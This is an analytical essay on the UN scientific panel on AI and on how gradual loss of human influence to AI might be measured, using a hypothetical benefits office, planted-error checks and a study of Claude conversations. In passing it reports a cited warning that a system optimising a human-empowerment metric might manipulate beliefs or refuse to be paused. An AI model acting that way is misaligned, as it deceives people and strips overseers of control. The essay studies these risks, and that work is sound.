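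On cyberattacks, for example, the panel can show a trend. The best score on a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. On shared reality, the panel describes mechanisms such as the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when fakes are so common that they can dismiss real evidence as fake. It also cites experiments in which additional training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive. But it doesn't measure whether people in any country have become worse at telling truth from falsehood. The panel relies on existing research, which includes many tests of what AI systems can do and far fewer of how they affect the societies that use them.

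Parts of the argument about gradual disempowerment appear in different chapters of the panel's report. The panel cites one scenario of full automation in which labour's share of output falls from around 60 per cent towards zero once machines do more than about 80 per cent of tasks. It also notes that governments that depend on taxing wages could lose revenue, that private firms make many of the important decisions about AI, and that AI helps states watch their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argued that changes like these would reinforce one another. The panel does not connect these points, and it lists the cumulative effects of AI on society among the gaps in the evidence.

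The panel's plans don't fill this gap either. It has named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as subjects for future briefs, along with uses of AI in fields such as courts and finance. The list is open-ended, so the panel could still add the loss of human influence.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July, at the first Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. Few scientific reports get such an audience within a week of publication, but the audience had no power to make decisions.

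Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The co-chairs' summary reflects the governments' priorities. An abstract of it, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, omits the panel's central warning about safeguards from its four areas of agreement: AI's promise and its wide-ranging effects, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

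The co-chairs echoed the panel in one phrase, writing that countries must build capacity, "not access alone", a distinction the panel had made in one of its main findings. But governments had ranked capacity-building first before they saw the report, so the panel may only have given them better words for something they already wanted.

Governments may also have influenced the panel. It chose capacity-building for its November brief, nine months after China had asked for it and four months after the Dialogue. The panel may well have picked the subject on its merits, and its founding resolution does mention capacity-building. Still, governments can influence a panel's choice of topics by repeating what they want, even if they cannot edit its text.

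The European Union told the Dialogue that the world needs a credible, independent scientific baseline. That same summer it finalized a 16-month postponement of its own rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so it is not evidence that the Union ignored the panel, but it does show that praising science commits a government to little. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

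The best evidence of the panel's influence comes from a private discussion among policy specialists on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised in August. Some participants thought the report had extended the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract and could not see what would follow from it. If the first group is right, the panel has had some influence on the agenda, which is the easiest kind to achieve.

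### Criticisms and replies

Oweke's main concern is that the panel began work without rules. Governments could not agree on detailed ones, so they passed a vague resolution and left the 40 members, four of whom hold their main jobs at large American technology firms, to write their own procedures while also producing a report. Oweke also sees an advantage, because the panel can choose its own methods and the form of its reports. If it had needed to wait for 193 governments to agree on its procedures, it might not have published anything yet.

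The presence of company scientists is easier to defend than the lack of published information about them. The ozone treaty's technology committees also relied on industry engineers, but rival firms could check each other's claims, whereas large AI developers may all want the same answer on how strictly to regulate AI. Candidates for the AI panel must disclose their conflicts of interest when they are nominated, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues want complete public declarations, like those the European Medicines Agency already provides for its experts. Publishing the disclosures would take little effort and address much of the suspicion about company scientists.

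The critics also want more detail about the panel's funding. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but doesn't give amounts or conditions. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism is not a rejection of the panel itself.

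Critics also complain that the panel smoothed over disagreement, though its mandate is to document it. This is only partly fair. On the economy, the panel cites both an American study that found a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also reports growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. But it presents no competing interpretations of deception by AI systems. Unlike the IPCC, it does not use a fixed scale for confidence, so readers cannot easily tell which findings are firm.

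Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warns against letting developers test their own systems but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. A panel that is allowed only to review existing research has little choice but to use such evidence, though it could explain how much it discounts it.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The European Union's 2024 law also left them out, but described AI systems as designed to operate with some autonomy. The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor design. Salvaggio argues that this draws attention to what the system does and away from the people who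 decided what it should do.

This criticism goes too far if applied to the whole report. The panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions in a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval, and it calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". But the point about wording is good, especially for diffuse risks. Leaving developers out of the definition makes it easier to think that nobody in particular is responsible, even though a handful of companies build the most capable systems. Ozone loss similarly looked like everyone's fault when people blamed spray cans, and it became much easier to control once governments dealt with the few firms that made the chemicals.

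The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, considers the panel redundant because UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency already work on AI. The panel's overlap with the International AI Safety Report is more serious. Pouget and colleagues had recommended separate bodies, but Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report for several important claims, including the evidence dilemma. A minister should therefore not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

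The panel has also found it hard to keep to the rule against prescribing policy. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs made no recommendations, because doing so would politicise the evidence. Yet the panel writes that agents are a change that "demands action" and that the most urgent shift in governance is from policing content to regulating how systems are designed. It calls a UN-based platform for continuing talks "one promising option" and suggests that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help. These statements are mild and many readers will agree with them, but a panel that depends on UN staff weakens its case when it speaks well of UN projects. Such passages lend some support to the American complaint.

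### Judging the panel so early

In its first year, the UN scientific panel on AI showed that 40 people from very different countries can agree on a text in about four months without governments editing it. A year is too short to tell whether their work will change laws, let alone affect the harms themselves. The UN's committee on radiation took almost three years to produce its first report, and the test-ban treaty came five years after that. The absence of new rules on AI so far is therefore not a bad sign, though a failure to publish anything useful would have been.

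Even a change in government policy would be hard to trace to the panel, because within the same few months governments also had a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, more capable models and a serious security incident to react to. As with the IPCC's reports, there is no comparison group.

The written submissions partly solve this problem. Governments ranked their priorities in them before the panel had published anything, which gives the UN a baseline. If the UN asks the same questions before the Dialogue in May 2027, it can see whether safety has moved up governments' lists and whether the change is largest on subjects that the panel covered in detail. Incidents and new models would also affect the answers, but comparing subjects would still give better evidence than speeches in Geneva. The Assembly may have only two annual reports to consider when it decides whether to keep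 the panel.

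## Whether loss of human influence to AI can be assessed in the same way

Scientists could assess ozone loss and climate change because they had, or eventually obtained, a defined quantity, a baseline, a causal model, a way to attribute the change to its cause, and a threshold. None of these exists in an agreed form for human influence over society.

| Requirement | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
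| Defined quantity | Amount of ozone overhead | Average surface temperature |
| Baseline | 1980 | Late nineteenth century |
| Causal model | Chlorine destroys ozone | Greenhouse gases trap heat |
| Attribution | Aircraft measurements over Antarctica | Model runs with and without human causes |
| Threshold | About 2 parts per billion of chlorine, the level when the ozone hole appeared | 1.5 or 2°C of warming, limits chosen by governments |

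The IPCC took about thirty years to settle attribution, so a panel on the loss of human influence to AI would not need to meet all five requirements before its first report. Researchers could probably meet most of them today for a single institution, but they are far from meeting them for a whole society.

### A benefits office hands over its decisions

In a hypothetical office, 200 caseworkers read and decide 100,000 disability claims a year. Then an AI system starts drafting each decision, and a caseworker signs or changes it. A few years later the system decides alone, and a person sees a claim only if the claimant appeals.

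During the drafting stage, the number of drafts that caseworkers change is the easiest thing to count. Suppose they change 12 per cent in the first year and 2 per cent in the third. The system may be making fewer mistakes, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the drafts. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, suggests that managers can tell which by sending overseers, in this case the caseworkers, examples they ought to flag and counting how many they miss.

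| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that caseworkers change | 12% | 2% |
| Planted errors that they catch | 80% | 40% |
| Implied share of drafts with a real error | 15% | 5% |
| Claims with an error nobody catches | 3% | 3% |

The third row is the first divided by the second. This calculation assumes that every change corrects an error and that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Between the two years, the system became three times as reliable, but the caseworkers became half as good at checking it. About 3,000 claimants get a wrong decision in both years, so an auditor who looked only at the accuracy of decisions would miss both changes.

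Once the system decides alone, the caseworkers have no influence over ordinary claims. The minister who writes the rules may gain influence, because software can apply a new rule to every claim on the same day, whereas 200 caseworkers would each interpret it a little differently. Claimants get faster decisions but lose a person who might have listened to unusual circumstances.

An assessor could count how many claims a person reads and how many appeals a person hears, and check whether a successful appeal changes later decisions. Counting cannot determine how much a caseworker's discretion is worth compared with a minister's control. An assessor who combined both into one score would have to make that political judgement.

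### Defining the quantity

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human influence from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). It defines influence as people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. Delegating decisions does not by itself count as a loss of influence, because people often keep the power to change the rules. For example, a parliament that hands claims to an AI system has not lost influence if it can take them back.

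The definition is sensible, but the score depends on who assigns it. The analysis acknowledges that assessors must judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. It also doesn't specify how influence is distributed, so a score of 0.7 could describe a country where everybody has a fair amount of say, or one where ministers have a great deal and claimants have hardly any.

Mathematical measures exist too. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops metrics of human power, based on people's capability to attain their goals, for an AI system to increase. It does not examine how people affect what other people can achieve, although voting, bargaining and persuasion all work that way. It also warns that a system pursuing the metric might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. A panel would use such a metric only for measurement,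 but institutions that knew their score might still learn to raise it without giving people any more say, much as governments learned to improve their position in the World Bank's business ranking.

Others count AI use instead. *Tracking AI Influence*, an online dashboard, gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* sets out the main objection, which is that such figures don't separate empowering from disempowering use. A programmer whose AI writes all the code may be able to build far more than before. In the benefits office, the system drafted every decision in both the first year and the third, so a measure of AI use would show no change even though the caseworkers' checking got much worse.

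The post proposes adding interviews and other social-science studies of the people who use AI in a given sector, which would help a good deal. Caseworkers might explain that they must write a page of justification each time they change a draft, or that a manager criticises anyone who changes many of them. Their low rate of changes would then reflect these pressures rather than trust in the software. A commenter on the post makes the related point that planted errors mostly detect failures somebody expected and can miss institutional ones, such as officials who see a problem but fear liability if they act.

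Interviews can miss a loss of influence because people may not notice it. Caseworkers may sincerely believe that they check every draft carefully even when they don't. An assessor therefore needs both kinds of evidence and should report any conflict between them.

### What researchers have measured so far

Most evidence concerns individuals rather than institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that evidence about effects on autonomy and society captures "snapshots", such as engagement figures and case studies, "but not the cumulative trajectory". It says the path from individual conversations with AI to outcomes such as civic participation is poorly understood. It also reports that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement. A government could therefore promise that a person checks every benefits decision without having a standard for judging whether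 the checks work.

The panel's findings on autonomy mostly concern chatbots. At least 24 per cent of American adults use them for therapy or companionship. Chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact does, but those designed to keep users engaged can encourage over-reliance and make people easier to manipulate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses in more detail how people's judgement changes. It describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires having one's own values and being able to act on them. It cites a clinical study as finding that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced. In that study, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which Polish doctors found a precancerous growth fell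 from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, which is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The study had no comparison group, so AI may not have caused all of the drop.

In a second study, a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they thought well of AI. This result is closer to the benefits office case, because changing a draft nearly always takes more effort than signing it. A third study, of 666 people, linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores on a critical thinking questionnaire, but this may be because people who dislike checking things use AI more.

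These findings make a loss of influence inside institutions plausible but do not show that it has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in this setting and few long-term studies. It calls the idea that individual effects could add up and cross a threshold for society "highly speculative", and says researchers lack methods for detecting such a combined effect.

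The largest study of actual use also covers only individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* treats people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they hold false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

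A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the team mainly measured the potential for these distortions. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations. Another rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe, and looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
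| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, conversations about software | under 1% |

The rates of actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. The rate of severe potential could be too high or too low. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent rated severe.

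Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. This is the closest published evidence of a trajectory, but people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the team could not identify the cause of the increase. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average. Most users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs still held them, which is a reason not to rely on interviews alone.

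Even a perfect version of this study would miss most of what happens in the benefits office, because a claimant turned down by an AI system never appears in anybody's chat history. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without the distortions they measured. The rate of these distortions, whether low or high, therefore does not show whether people are losing influence over society. The team recommends user interviews, studies that follow people across many conversations, and randomised trials.

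### Choosing a baseline and a threshold

A reasonable baseline year would be 2022, the last before chatbots came into wide use. A baseline has to be fixed, but it does not have to be a good state. In 2022 many people had little say over anything, and simpler software already handled routine claims in some places. Similarly, ozone had already begun to decline by 1980, the year used as the baseline for its recovery.

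Nobody planted errors or interviewed caseworkers systematically in 2022, so assessors can recover only some of the missing information from case files, staff numbers and appeal records. The rest depends on memory. A caseworker hired after the system arrived has never decided a claim alone and may think that signing drafts is simply the job, much as young fishers in the Gulf of California did not know which species had disappeared. Researchers should therefore start by interviewing people who are about to retire.

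*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful threshold, counting surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. In a single office, an assessor could estimate how long regaining it would take. If 40 of the 200 caseworkers remain and the office can train 40 more a year, a return to human decisions would take four years. It would take longer if the only people able to train new caseworkers had left, or if a supplier owned the records.

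The office could check the estimate by deciding one week's claims each year without the system. Some researchers propose "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether staff depend too much on AI.

Parliament might then require the office to be able to return to human decisions within one year. Choosing one year instead of three would be a political decision, like choosing 1.5°C as the limit for warming. Nobody can make even a rough estimate of this kind for the economy or culture. That matters because cooperation in the laboratory games collapsed when the threshold was too uncertain.

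### Whether AI would be the cause

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the gradual scenario to a simple chain in which AI systems gain general capabilities and displace human labour, and people then lose autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues give a fuller account, but neither version predicts how much influence people lose when AI takes over a given share of the work, in the way that chlorine chemistry predicts ozone loss.

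Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios have a more basic problem than missing numbers, because they under-specify the social mechanisms by which people respond to a technology. The scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it, so in them society moves towards disaster with little opposition. Workers have organised against new technologies before, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers contested the use of AI in their 2023 strike. Europe, China and the United States also have different institutions, so they may follow separate paths. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and sudden shifts rather than smooth decline.

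Leaving resistance out of a causal model is a serious gap. Kulveit and colleagues did discuss it, arguing that a state with AI-equipped security forces could prevent effective protest, but Jedlička considers their treatment too slight. Resistance can also fail, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

Jedlička names no evidence that would prompt a change of mind. The closest the paper comes is a call for research into the conditions under which a particular mechanism becomes decisive. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest suddenly broke out. Twenty years of steady decline would therefore fit both accounts.

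The accounts differ on whether societies can still correct themselves. Assessors could measure this by recording how long institutions take to restore human control after an obvious failure, and whether the delay is growing. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is one example, though it used simple automation rather than modern AI. From 2016 the government averaged people's annual incomes by computer and used the results to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Critics objected early, but the government did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019. Resistance worked, as Jedlička would expect, but it took more than three years. Assessors would need a record of many such cases to tell whether correction is getting slower.

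Attributing changes to a cause is easier in a benefits office than in climate science. If a government introduces an AI system in some local offices before others, in random order, researchers can compare the offices that have it with those that don't yet. They could then learn whether changes in caseworkers' skills, successful appeals and claimants' sense of being heard are due to the system or to something else, such as budget cuts.

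No similar comparison is available for a whole society, because AI is spreading through most countries at once. Voters may lose influence because of AI, but also because of lobbying, weaker parties or a government that changes the election rules. Climate scientists could tell causes apart by their patterns of warming, but nobody has identified a pattern of lost influence that only AI would produce.

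### A feasible periodic assessment

A panel could still start with institutions where the loss of human influence can be measured, and widen its scope as methods improve. Most of what it would need already exists in other fields.

| Feature | How it would work | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors as valued components | Follow a few areas, such as benefits, courts, hiring and news | Cumulative-effects assessment |
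| Fixed baseline | Compare every report with 2022 | Ozone panels, cumulative-effects assessment |
| Stated confidence | Rate the evidence and agreement behind each finding | IPCC |
| Structured expert judgement | Collect estimates where data fail, and publish the reasons | IPCC, maps of human impact on the oceans |
| Practical alternatives | Ask practitioners how to keep people in control, and at what cost | Ozone technology panel |
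| Regular link to decisions | Report every four years, before a scheduled review of the rules | Ozone panels |
| Named respondent | Require a particular body to reply | Cumulative-effects assessment |

The panel should report on each sector separately. Adding benefits offices, courts and news together would require weighting unlike things, as the ocean maps did, and would hide the disagreements over whose influence matters. Separate confidence ratings would also show readers how well the evidence supports each finding. For example, the panel might report with high confidence that people now read half as many claims as in 2022, but with low confidence that claimants have less effect on the result.

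At first, much of the assessment would have to rely on expert judgement. In a structured exercise, each expert privately gives a range and the reasons for it, sees the others' anonymised answers, and then revises. Organisers can include questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many claims will be read by a person next year. If the experts are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the true answers will fall within their 90 per cent ranges.

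There is a real risk that the panel's estimates will be poorly calibrated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, found that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get and that methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic scenarios are limited. It covers cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, but not the displacement of workers. Estimates of human influence would probably be worse, because experts disagree about what they are estimating. Someone who forecasts claim numbers well may also have no special insight into the future of democracy. The panel should therefore report the spread of opinion, not only an average, and include caseworkers and claimants among those it consults.

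Most of all, the panel needs a named respondent, someone required to answer its findings. Without one, a panel on human influence would soon have "no one to tell", like British Columbia's forest watchdog. For the benefits office, a law could require the minister to answer each finding in parliament within six months, either accepting it or explaining why not. Britain's Climate Change Act already requires the government to respond to its advisers' yearly progress reports. The panel would not gain regulatory power, since the minister could still refuse to change anything, but any refusal would be public.

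In other sectors, it is less obvious who should respond to an assessment. No single body runs the news, for example, and a minister responsible for protecting people's influence over it could easily end up increasing the government's influence.

Somebody would also have to collect the data. A national audit office would be a better choice than a benefits ministry to plant the errors and run the yearly week without AI. The ministry saves money when the AI system replaces caseworkers, so it has a reason not to look closely for errors that caseworkers have missed. The UN panel on AI cannot collect the data because its mandate covers only existing research.
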